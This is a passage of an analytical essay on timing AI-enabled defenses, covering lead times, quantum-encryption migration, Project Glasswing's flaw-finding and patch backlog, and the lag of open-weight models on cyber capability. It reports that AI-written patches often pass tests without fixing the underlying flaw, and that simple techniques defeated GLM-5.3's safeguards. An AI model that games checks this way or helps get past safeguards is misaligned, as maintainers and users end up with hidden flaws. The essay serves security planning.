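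In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) uses a simpler rule for his own donations, which is to give an equal amount each year until AI transforms the world so completely that his money no longer matters. With a median estimate of seven years until then, he should donate about 20 percent of his starting wealth in the first year and less each year after that. The model leaves out investment returns. A commenter suggested that specialized AI funds might return 50 to 100 percent a year, which would be a strong reason to wait, but Dickens thought a few good years were poor evidence that such returns would continue. Peter McCluskey said he expects other people's donations to grow, which affects his own timing. If many others will soon pay for the same defense, an early dollar may do more than a later one.

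### The value of keeping an option open

In the simple model, the team chooses its date in advance, but a real team that hasn't yet committed its money can change its plans in response to a better tool or news about the threat. Economists call the benefit of this flexibility option value.

Balcer and Lippman (1984), in *Technological expectations and adoption of improved technology*, studied a firm deciding when to replace its equipment as better versions keep appearing. The firm can't influence progress, and it revises its expectations as time passes since the last advance. It should buy the best version available once its own equipment has fallen behind by more than a certain amount. If no advance comes for a while, a version the firm had passed over may become worth buying.

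A defender might follow the same rule. If an AI company announces a better model for the spring, the defender could sensibly delay a purchase, then buy the current model if spring passes without a release. Weiss (1994), in *The Effects of Expectations on Technology Adoption*, found evidence that expected improvements influence when real buyers adopt a technology.

*The Timing of New Technology Adoption* (Hoppe, 2002) surveys later models in which both the timing and the value of the next advance are uncertain. A firm that can adopt only once should hold out for a better technology than the first one whose expected benefits exceed its costs, because buying early gives up the chance to choose something better. Such waits can be long. American steelmakers had access to a much better furnace from 1949, but the first major producer waited until 1964 to adopt it.

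New information can reverse the answer in the simple model. In the first case, the cost halves every year, the loss is $1 billion, and the team should start now. Suppose instead that the threat has an even chance of being real, and the team will learn in six months whether it is. If the threat is real, it arrives at a rate of 0.2 a year, so the average rate is still 0.1 a year.

Starting now costs $100 million. Waiting six months carries an expected loss of about $48 million. The team then buys the defense for $71 million only if the threat is real, which adds about $35 million on average. Waiting becomes the better choice because its total cost is $83 million. Without knowing whether the threat is real, the same wait would cost $118 million.

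The business models leave out most of what makes waiting dangerous for a defender. A firm that delays a purchase loses some profit but can still buy later, while a city that delays its defenses can't undo the delay once a pandemic has begun. Starting a defense preserves the option of being protected, just as waiting preserves the option of spending the money differently. In Hoppe's survey, competing firms can adopt sooner because moving first might give them an advantage, and a defender facing an attacker has a similar reason to hurry.

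Better information about AI timelines is worth the most to people who would otherwise spend heavily now. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, a follow-up to Cook and Corlouer's work, finds that the potential gains are largest for those already convinced that AGI is near. They give up the most future capacity by spending early, so they lose the most if they are wrong.

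Cook and Corlouer also tried adding a "fire alarm", a warning that reveals the date of AGI shortly before it arrives. A fund that could spend a tenth of its money in the six months after the alarm did 36 percent better on their measure of success. The best plan was also to spend more before the alarm, rather than save more to be ready for it. They were unsure why, but suggested that the alarm might work like a larger budget, which brings the fund within reach of the steep part of the S-shaped curve.

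A team can often start building while it finds out whether the threat is real. The library team could pay for the first few modules and, if the threat turns out not to be real, stop and lose only what it spent on them. If the threat is real, the team would already be partway through the job. Waiting for information makes more sense when the first payment is large and can't be recovered, as with a factory.

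## How much does slow deployment force an early start?

The cost model so far assumed that a defense works as soon as the team buys it. But most defenses take months to test, approve and install, and better AI shortens only some of that time. The slow steps determine how early the team has to begin, but they don't change how worthwhile it is to wait for faster tools.

### Fixed time in the formula

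Split the lead time into A months of work that AI speeds up and B months of fixed time. If the team waits s months and the speed of its tools doubles every d months, the defense is in use at:

finish = s + A × 2^(−s/d) + B

Each day of waiting delays the start by a day and shortens only the AI work, A. The fixed time, B, therefore doesn't affect the best wait, which is d × log2(A × ln 2 / d) if A is more than d/ln 2, and zero otherwise, where d is the doubling time. But B delays the finish by its full length. With 24 months of AI work and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the best wait is about 8 months whether the fixed time is zero or 20 months, but the finish moves from month 13 to month 33.

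A planner who treats a whole project as AI work can start much too late. Suppose a project would take 24 months today, but AI speeds up only 4 of them. If the planner puts all 24 months into the wait calculation, the team will wait 8 months and expect to finish at month 13. It will actually finish at month 29, five months later than if it had started at once. Waiting never helps this project because its 4 months of AI work are below the threshold of 5.2 months. The first month of delay shortens the work by only three weeks.

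Fixed time also limits how far better tools can postpone the latest safe start. If the threat date is 30 months away, this team could wait 6 months and still finish in time with today's tools. With faster tools, it could wait about 9 months. Even with infinitely fast AI, it could wait only 10, because the last 20 months of work can't be shortened.

In the cost model, adding fixed time hardly changes the best wait if the yearly risk stays the same, because a month's delay adds a month of exposure however long the fixed time is. If the risk is rising, more fixed time shortens the best wait, because the extra month of exposure comes later, when the risk is higher. In the earlier example of a $1 billion loss, where the cost halves and the risk doubles every four months, the best wait was 2.2 months for a defense that worked immediately. With five months or more of fixed time, the best choice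 is to start now.

"Fixed" here means only that better AI doesn't make a step faster. Money, an emergency or a change in the rules may still shorten an approval. Better AI may also end up speeding up some steps that look fixed, for example if regulators come to accept simulated tests.

### Steps that can overlap and steps that can't

The team should begin at once on the fixed steps that don't need the finished product. In the library example, coding takes six months and the fixed steps take nine. Suppose the team spends four of those nine months finding test devices and agreeing on an approval process with the companies that ship the library. If it does this while the AI writes code, the lead time falls from 15 months to 11.

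Starting the slow steps early can let a team wait for better AI without delaying the project. Suppose a project needs 12 months to get permission to use a test site and 4 months of coding with today's models. If the team applies for permission now, it can leave the coding until about month 11.5. If AI coding speed doubles every 3.6 months, the coding will then take two weeks and finish just as the permission arrives, though this leaves no slack if the coding goes wrong.

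Other steps have to happen in order, a constraint Toby Ord called serial depth. Suppose a repair to hospital equipment needs ten rounds of work, each with one week of AI coding and five weeks of testing, and each round depends on the results of the last. The repair would take 60 weeks. AI that codes a hundred times faster would reduce this to just over 50 weeks, and running more copies of the model wouldn't help. Only a model that needed fewer rounds could save much more time.

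In his essay for the Global Priorities Project, Ord suggested that a long chain of research might have to start early because adding more people at the end brings diminishing returns. He was less certain of this than of his other arguments about timing. He didn't know how many years ahead the work had to begin, but the business examples he knew of suggested a couple of years at most. That is short compared with the decades he was planning for, but long for AI, since there would be almost seven doublings in two years at METR's latest rate.

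### When the start is already late

The mathematician Michele Mosca devised a simple test for whether an organization has waited too long to start a slow defense. His concern was quantum computers, which could break the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic if engineers can build them large enough. Encryption that should resist them already exists, and the US standards agency NIST published its first standards for it in 2024. But organizations have to replace the old encryption in every product and system that uses it.

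Let x be the number of years that data must stay secret, y the number of years the migration will take, and z the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old encryption. Mosca's inequality holds that the organization is already late if:

x + y > z

The secrecy period matters because an attacker can copy encrypted data today and store it until a quantum computer can decrypt it. Data sent under the old encryption on the last day of the migration, y years from now, must stay secret for another x years. If a quantum computer arrives before those x years are up, the attacker can read the data while it still needs to be secret.

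In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to find their vulnerable systems and make a plan by 2028, move the most urgent ones by 2031, and finish by 2035. A European Union roadmap from June 2025 set a deadline of the end of 2030 for high-risk uses. In a 2024 draft, NIST proposed disallowing the old methods after 2035.

At the end of 2026, a hospital has records that must stay secret for 25 years. If it finishes migrating at the end of 2035, y is 9 and x + y is 34, so it is already late if a quantum computer can break the old encryption before the end of 2060. If it prioritizes these records and moves them by the end of 2031, that date becomes the end of 2056. Even if it migrated instantly, the records it has already sent would be at risk until the end of 2051.

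For digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update is genuine, x is often close to zero, because an attacker gains little from forging a signature that nobody relies on any more. The official deadlines then only need to fall before a quantum computer can forge signatures, but they may not. In 2015 Mosca estimated a one in seven chance that a quantum computer would break a standard form of public-key encryption by 2026, and a one in two chance by 2031. If one did so in 2031, systems that migrated in 2035 would have been open to forgery for four years.

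AI could speed up part of the migration, such as finding and rewriting old encryption code, but it would do less to replace cards, sensors and other hardware that can't accept the new methods. The hospital also exposes another month of records with each month it waits for better AI, even if the quantum computer is decades away, whereas the software library team loses nothing by being unprotected until someone attacks.

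### Project Glasswing

The best recent evidence on slow deployment comes from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort to have defenders search important software for flaws. Anthropic launched it on April 7, 2026 with eleven named partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It also gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. It added about 150 organizations in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

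The model was good at finding flaws. It found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and a 16-year-old one in FFmpeg, which handles video in many products. Automated tests had run the faulty line in FFmpeg five million times without catching it.

The partners searched their own software, while Anthropic searched more than 1,000 open-source projects. For a minority of the open-source findings, one of six outside security firms reproduces the problem and reassesses its severity. Someone then checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the maintainers, who design and release a patch. Anthropic sends many other findings straight to maintainers without this review, sometimes at their request.

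The next table shows how far the open-source findings had progressed. It excludes the more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws that partners had found by May, mostly in their own software.

| Stage | High or critical severity, May 22 | All severities, May 22 | All severities, November 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 6,202 | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Findings checked by people | 1,752 | – | 6,376 |
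| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | – | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 75 | 97 | 629 |

The first column starts with the model's own severity ratings. People checked 1,752 of the findings and confirmed 1,094 as real and of high or critical severity. Coopersmith (2026), in the mailing-list message *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, also gives the May totals for all severities and notes that "disclosed" means reported to maintainers, not made public. The November figures come from Anthropic's (2026) running count on the same dashboard. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings had gone to maintainers without outside review.

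In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a high- or critical-severity flaw at two weeks. That average presumably covers only flaws already patched, which would leave out the slowest repairs. Several maintainers said they were severely short of capacity, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

In May, Anthropic could partly explain the low number of patches by saying the project was new, since maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public. That explanation had weakened by November, more than five months later, when maintainers had patched only about 12 percent of the reported flaws, up from 6 percent in May. Anthropic also said that its reports were adding to an already overloaded system.

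The dashboard totals also allow a comparison of how fast flaws are found and repaired. Anthropic counted 421 patches in early September, so maintainers were patching about 100 flaws a month both before and after that date, while the rate of new candidates from Anthropic's models rose at least fivefold. At 100 patches a month, clearing the flaws already reported by November would take nearly four years. That estimate is too pessimistic if many of the reports are wrong or the count misses many patches, but it shows why a flaw that takes two weeks to repair can wait longer than that for a fix. Each new report joins a queue, so the wait grows as finding flaws gets easier.

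A model better at finding flaws would not have shortened this queue. If Anthropic had waited six months for a stronger model, maintainers would have started these repairs six months later, with no more people to make them. But this justifies starting only some of the searching early. In November, more than 25,000 candidates had still not been looked at by anyone outside Anthropic. Anthropic could have left much of that search to a later, cheaper model without delaying any patches.

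Anthropic might have gained more by spending earlier on people to check and repair flaws. Its initial commitment of computing credits was up to 25 times as large as its donations to open-source security. In August it launched a $35 million fund to help secure open-source software, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

### The critics and the public ledger

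In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) wrote in June that there was "something fishy about the data" and that Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem. He found it strange that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws, and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding them. One commenter replied that Schneier couldn't know this without the data he was asking for. Another suspected that the maintainers were overwhelmed.

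Anthropic argues that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers. It publishes a ledger with a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so anyone can check the details against the fingerprint once Anthropic reveals them. This answers part of Schneier's complaint, since Anthropic can't quietly rewrite a finding afterwards, but outsiders still can't judge most of the flaws for themselves.

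Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck checked Anthropic's claims against the November ledger. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixed findings, 419 withdrawn findings and 1,654 duplicates. Garrity calls the 217 fixes out of 37,966 findings "a staggering failure" and doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2 percent of the findings its outside firms reviewed were real.

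The comparison of fixed with withdrawn findings is weaker than it looks. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding can count as withdrawn because Anthropic retracted it, because it repeated a known problem, or because someone edited its details and gave it a new entry. A duplicate is a real or supposed flaw that Anthropic had listed twice. Neither the withdrawn count nor the duplicate count therefore measures false alarms. Garrity's percentage also includes tens of thousands of candidates that nobody had reported to maintainers, so maintainers had little chance to fix them.

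The number of fixes is a more serious problem. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) relays VulnCheck's breakdown of the ledger, which implies that Anthropic had reported 5,083 findings, almost the same as the dashboard's 5,087. But the dashboard has 629 patches and the ledger has 217. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had pointed out the same kind of gap in September, when the totals were 421 and 202. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the ledger probably misses many repairs, since VulnCheck's own tracking found 442 published flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic. Maintainers had patched only about 4 percent of the findings they received by the ledger's count, or 12 percent by the dashboard's.

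Garrity is also right that the 94.2 percent success rate is a poor measure of how useful the reports are. The rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers choose not to fix, and it leaves out findings that Anthropic sent without checking them. In November Anthropic lowered its total of reported flaws after discovering that many duplicated its other findings, so some maintainers had received the same bug more than once.

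The model's severity ratings can also waste maintainers' time. Among findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5 percent as high or critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3 percent that way. Anthropic explains that Claude rates each flaw before hearing from the maintainers, who often have project-specific rules. Even if that explanation is fair, a maintainer who can repair only a few flaws a week still has to work out which ones matter.

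VulnCheck adds that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published flaws. If so, the delay may have done little harm so far. The low count is less reassuring about the thousands of flaws still unpatched, because most are secret and will become easier to find as attackers get better models.

### Can AI do the repairs as well?

In October, Anthropic responded to the shortage of people by making it easier for maintainers to skip the outside review. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes a free scanner that sends reports straight to projects that ask for them. This gets reports out faster but leaves the maintainers to sort them. According to VulnCheck, Daniel Stenberg of curl had assessed 25 of 34 such reports by early November. He judged that 19 were not security flaws and confirmed six, all low severity. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*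 (2026) acknowledges that many projects already have more reports than they can handle, and recommends the service only to those that are keeping up.

AI could shorten the queue much more if it wrote patches that maintainers could trust. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested AI-written patches for six serious flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, in software including Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They had ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write the patches, in some runs with only one attempt and in others with the chance to test the patch and try again. A patch succeeded only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

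Both models had a low success rate. They often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a check that passed the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to introduce or hide problems than to fix them, and that skilled engineers who know the code should supervise it. They chose complicated flaws, so the models would probably do better on ordinary ones, and newer models have come out since.

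Tests can also make AI repairs look better than they are. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*, reports research showing that an AI patch can stop a program from crashing without fixing the underlying bug, and that benchmark scores often don't reflect the difference. A maintainer who relies on such a test might close the report while the flaw remains. Careful review prevents this but takes the time that the AI patch was meant to save.

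Companies that repair their own code have had better results. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with an earlier model two Firefox versions before. Anthropic attributes its customers' speed largely to their fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. These figures don't show how many of the patches were complete, but they suggest that much of the delay in open source comes from who does the work and how they coordinate it.

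A small library team can't match Mozilla's engineering staff, but it can prepare in similar ways by recruiting reviewers, automating its tests and agreeing on a release process before the reports arrive. Those steps take time whichever model finds the flaws. The team would still have to get each patch onto users' machines, a stage that Anthropic's count of 629 patches doesn't cover.

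## Do defenders get the tools before attackers do?

An unrepaired flaw does little harm until an attacker finds it. Defenders with a better model than attackers can therefore tolerate some delay, but only until attackers get an equally good model. Which side gains a capability first can matter more than how fast AI improves.

### When a small speed-up changes the outcome

This is why Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, in their Forethought paper, consider small speed-ups to protective tools so important. They add that one group can often speed up a protective tool without anyone's permission, while delaying a dangerous one may require wide agreement.

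Whether speeding up a defense gets it into use before attackers gain the capability it counters depends on how late it would otherwise be. Suppose it would come three months after. Speeding it up by one month would still leave it two months late, while speeding it up by four months would put it in use a month early.

Planners rarely know how late a defense will be. If it could arrive anywhere from two years before the attack capability to two years after it, with every date equally likely, speeding it up by three months has about a 6 percent chance of making it arrive first when it otherwise wouldn't have. If the range is only six months either way, the chance is 25 percent. The argument for speeding up is therefore strongest when the two capabilities are likely to arrive close together.

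In computer security, the same AI model often gives both defenders and attackers their tools. When it does, faster AI progress brings both sets of tools forward equally and doesn't change which side gets them first. If defenders need that model before they can begin, they have to complete all their preparations during their head start, the time between their getting access and attackers getting it. To finish in time, they can prepare faster, lengthen the head start, or find a way to begin before the capability appears.

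A defense still has some value if it arrives after attackers have the tools. When attacks are repeated, it prevents the later ones, so each month saved in building it removes a month of exposure. But the first release of an engineered pathogen could do most of the damage, and a defense that arrives afterwards would be too late to prevent it.

### How long is the head start?

Most leading AI companies keep their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, private. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own computers, so once a company publishes them, it can't withdraw the model, monitor its users, or stop them from removing its safeguards. Defenders should therefore assume that attackers have a capability by the time an open-weight model has it, if not before. Attackers may take longer to use it, but defenders can't count on that.

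Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, measures this gap with a cybersecurity version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines results from several tests into one score. The best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, with a score of 160. Stewart gives the scores of the nearest closed models as 157 for GPT-5.4 in March, 162 for GPT-5.5 in April, and 165 for Claude Mythos Preview, also in April. GLM-5.3 was therefore about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Some scores come from only a few tests, so a difference of two or three points may not mean much.

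Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured general ability instead, using an index that puts older and newer models on one scale. For each major open-weight model, he counted the time from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were two to six months behind at release.

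By December 3, Kimi's lag had grown to 93 days, because 29 more days had passed without a better open-weight model. But defenders had only the first 64 days to prepare for what Kimi can do. Epoch's figure also overstates the time defenders had, because it counts up to October, although Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. A closed model had first reached that score in April, so by Raschka's method the head start was only four to five months.

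Government testers got similar results for an earlier model, GLM-5.2, released in June. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), found it four months behind the best closed models on 70 short security tasks and almost seven months behind on simulated company networks. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), put it level with a February model on security and with a December 2025 model overall. A Lyptus Research study, described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*, used 291 tasks and put open models 5.7 months behind.

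| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, counted to October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Barry's data, by Raschka's method | The same index, counted to the release of the weights | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI | Security tasks and simulated networks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI | Security tests | about 4 months |
| The Decoder, on Lyptus Research | Length of security tasks | 5.7 months |
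| Raschka | General ability, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 2 months |

It isn't clear whether the gap is shrinking. AISI's estimate has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. But for general ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of three months in October 2025 and four months from January to May 2026.

The gap can also be smaller than average on the skill that attackers want most. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws, and that it beat Claude Fable 5, which is about two months older, on a test of finding known flaws.

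### How attackers catch up

Even if no company published its model's weights, more and more people could train an equally good model, because training one keeps getting cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of this. The "access effect" lets more people reach a given level of performance. The "performance effect" gives everyone better performance for the same money, so the biggest spenders usually stay ahead and are the first to discover new capabilities, including dangerous ones.

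This gives a rough estimate of how long a poorer group has to wait. If the cost of training a model to a given level falls k-fold a year, a group with 1/R of the leader's budget can afford it after:

lag in years = ln R / ln k

Pilz and colleagues cite an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which means the cost fell about 3.8-fold a year. At that rate, a group with a hundredth of the leader's budget would be three and a half years behind. The lag could be longer if the leaders keep their best methods secret. An open-weight release shortens the lag to months, because attackers don't have to train anything.

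Attackers may not have to wait for an open-weight release. A foreign government or a well-organized criminal group could steal a closed model's weights. A state with enough chips could train its own model without announcing it. Less capable attackers could try to get past the safeguards on a public model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Anthropic's tests, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time and never defeated those on Claude models. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, and safeguards that withstand simple techniques may not withstand better ones.

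Attackers can also get more out of an existing model by letting it use more tokens. When Lyptus Research raised GPT-5.3 Codex's limit from two million tokens to ten million, the model's time horizon on security tasks rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours. Tests with low token limits can therefore make attackers seem further behind than they are.

The lag in cybersecurity is weak evidence about biology, where attackers might not be behind at all. Pilz and colleagues point out that some specialized biological models need very little computing power. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much as GPT-3, so a small group might reach a dangerous capability before the leading companies do. Even a large lead might not be enough for defenders, because a very good protein model may not quickly find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker model.

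Defenders have better prospects in software. By the time GLM-5.3 caught up with April's models, the best closed models had improved further, and by October they scored 171 on Epoch's index. Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use such a lead to find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. This works only if defenders can also fix the flaws and deliver the fixes, which Project Glasswing's partners found much slower than discovering the flaws.

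### The adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders should plan around the delay before capabilities spread instead of trying to stop the spread. She points out that governments can track the few companies that train the most expensive models, but that the cost of reproducing a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, keeps falling. Controls on that capability would therefore have to become more invasive over time, and would work less well. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics chip match the leading models within a year.

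She calls the time available to prepare an "adaptation buffer". In her account, it begins when people can clearly forecast a dangerous capability, possibly before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. Society can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's spread or forecasting it earlier. She thought the buffer for AI that helps novices create known pathogens had already begun when OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help.

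Forecasting can give defenders more time to prepare than the lag of open-weight models does. Suppose a certain kind of attack needs a time horizon of 12 hours, and the best closed models have reached three hours, as they had in early 2026. Lyptus Research estimates that the horizon on security tasks doubles every 5.7 months. At that rate, closed models would reach 12 hours in 11.4 months and open ones 5.7 months later, giving defenders about 17 months to prepare.

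The same data show that such a forecast can easily be wrong. If attackers can get a 10.5-hour horizon from today's closed models by spending more on each task, most of the expected progress has already happened. Open models would then reach 12 hours in about seven months, and a defender who planned a one-year project around the first forecast would finish five months late.

Much of what Toner suggests doing with the buffer doesn't need advanced AI. Examples include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and training the operators of critical infrastructure. She admits buffers may be too short if AI advances very quickly, and says she would be pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrived within a few years.

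### Restricted release

Anthropic gave defenders a head start with Mythos Preview, beginning on April 7. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote that models with similar offensive skill "have now arrived" with GLM-5.3. The head start lasted less than five months if it ended with the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That was too short for open-source maintainers to patch most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

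The restriction probably still kept something useful from attackers that summer, because the best open-weight model that AISI and CAISI had tested by July was at most level with models from February. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) had already argued in June that open-weight models made the restriction pointless, just after the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries warned that AI was speeding up attacks. That argument was much stronger by September.

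Anthropic still uses restricted access. According to its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos 5.2. Everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. OpenAI also requires organizations to register before using its most capable models for security work, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Z.ai instead held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners worked with the model.

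Defenders can search a library for flaws in two weeks, but that is hardly enough time to get the fixes to users. Although Anthropic's rules have no end date, defenders' head start ends, at the latest, when another company publishes an equally capable model. Until then, the rules mainly stop attackers from using Anthropic's own model.

Restricting access also shuts out some defenders. In the comments on Schneier's *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (2026), a reader quotes Anil Madhavapeddy, who helps maintain the compiler for the OCaml programming language. Madhavapeddy said that small maintainers still had no access to the leading models and asked Project Glasswing to include his team. A developer that accepts more applicants gives more defenders a head start, but each addition slightly raises the chance that an attacker gets access too.

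### How soon attacks follow discovery

Once attackers have a capable model, defenders have less time to deal with each new flaw. Blake (2026), in *AI Exploitation Window Now Under 24 Hours, Microsoft Finds*, reports a median of less than 24 hours between the discovery of a flaw and its exploitation, citing Microsoft's 2026 Digital Defense Report. Blake describes the end point both as "weaponization", which suggests a working attack exists, and as active exploitation, which means someone is using it, so it is unclear which one the median measures. The median also presumably leaves out flaws that nobody exploits, which may be the great majority, as they were among the published flaws that VulnCheck attributed to Anthropic.

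Even keeping the details secret may no longer protect users for long. In August 2026, Madhavapeddy found that his AI agents could locate a flaw when he knew only roughly what it was about, before any patch was public. Schneier quotes this and a comment by the programmer Simon Willison, who thinks such speed is incompatible with how open-source projects handle embargoes. During an embargo, the few people who know about a flaw keep it quiet while they prepare a repair. If a rumor is enough to find the flaw, a careless remark can expose it before the repair is ready.

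Publishing a repair can also expose people who haven't installed it. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports experiments by Epoch AI in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on six recent releases of Firefox for about $1,000 per release. The model worked from repairs that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. These were tests rather than real attacks, but many criminals could afford that price.

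Slow delivery of repairs is more dangerous after the defenders' head start ends than during it. A repair that takes a month to reach users may cause little trouble while only trusted defenders have a capable model. Once a capable open-weight model is available, any attacker who has it can spend that month using the published repair against users who haven't received it.

Some of this may already be happening. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) describes a rush of critical flaws made public in late October, known as "Black October", and cites reports that emergency response teams were under strain. He also sees the growing number of people working to repair the internet's software as a sign that defenders were doing their job. The rise in published flaws is a reason not to rely on Epoch's earlier finding that incidents had stayed flat, though it doesn't prove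 that successful attacks increased.

### Which defenses can wait for the capability?

The latest date defenders can safely start is the date a closed model first has the capability, plus the head start, minus the lead time. The table compares Epoch's estimate of the lag with the two months Raschka measured for Kimi at release.

| Lead time | Latest safe start with a 6-to-7-month head start | Latest safe start with a 2-month head start |
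|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 5.5 to 6.5 months after the capability appears | 1.5 months after |
| One year | 5 to 6 months before | 10 months before |
| Five years | 53 to 54 months before | 58 months before |

Defenders can wait for the capability in either case if the defense takes only two weeks. A company that runs its own online service might repair it that quickly, because nobody else has to install the update. But the two weeks have to include any time spent in a queue, which for open-source maintainers can be far longer than the repair itself.

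A one-year defense has to start before the capability appears, so the team must begin with the AI it already has. The library rewrite takes longer, 15 months with the models of January 2027, so it would have to start eight or nine months before the new capability arrives. If the team waited for the new model, and that model sped up the coding as much as the January 2028 models would, the rewrite would still take ten months, which is at least three months too long.

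The length of the head start hardly matters for a defense that takes five years to build, such as replacing the equipment in hospitals or power stations. Five extra months of restricted release would only let planners start five months later on a project that has to begin almost five years ahead. The harder problem is choosing a defense about four and a half years before the capability exists. At METR's latest rate, the time horizon would double about 15 times in that period, and nobody can forecast in detail what AI will be able to do by then. It makes more sense to spend those years on defenses that work against many possible threats, such as the broad-spectrum antivirals on Toner's list or hospital equipment with software that is easy to update.

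## Which work loses its value when stronger AI arrives?

The earlier a team starts building a defense, the more time there is for better AI to make the work pointless. If a team spends six months building a repair tool in 2027, an ordinary model may be able to do everything the tool does by 2028. This is a stronger argument for waiting than the wait calculation, because it applies even to a team that can switch to each new model as it comes out.

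### Nearsightedness

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) compares planners to nearsighted people, who see distant things less clearly. He imagines a researcher who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer. She might then learn that AI was not the main danger, that she had studied the wrong part of the problem, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy work would have achieved more. In each case, some of her effort would have been wasted through bad luck.

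Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. A few moderate losses can multiply to a reduction of about that size. Suppose early work has a 50 percent chance of addressing the right problem and a 50 percent chance of being work that nobody else would have done, and that later tools will cut the time needed to 40 percent. An hour of early work is then worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or a tenth, of an hour of later work.

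Most of the risk Ord had in mind lay 25 to 35 years away. If the tenfold difference built up evenly over that time, each year of waiting would make an hour of work only 7 to 10 percent more valuable, which is a weak reason to delay anything by a year. But tools now improve much faster than he assumed. At the rate Roodman measured, the price of some AI labor falls 13-fold in a year. People learn which dangers matter much more slowly, so better tools are the main reason for a short delay.

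Ord thought an early hour spent building up resources or choosing a better direction could be worth ten times as much as a later one. He also accepted that some specific research has to come early, to find out whether a risk is real or to attract other researchers to it.

### How early effort is wasted

Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) describes several ways an attempt to speed up a useful AI application can have no lasting effect. Companies may already have taken the best opportunities, or they may respond to a charity's investment by investing less themselves, leaving the application about where it would have been anyway. Automation may make the work trivially easy to repeat once costs fall. The underlying technology may also change, as it did when deep learning made earlier translation software obsolete.

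Suppose the library team spends the spring writing elaborate instructions to stop its current model from making certain mistakes. By autumn, another company might sell a product that prevents those mistakes, or a new model might not make them.

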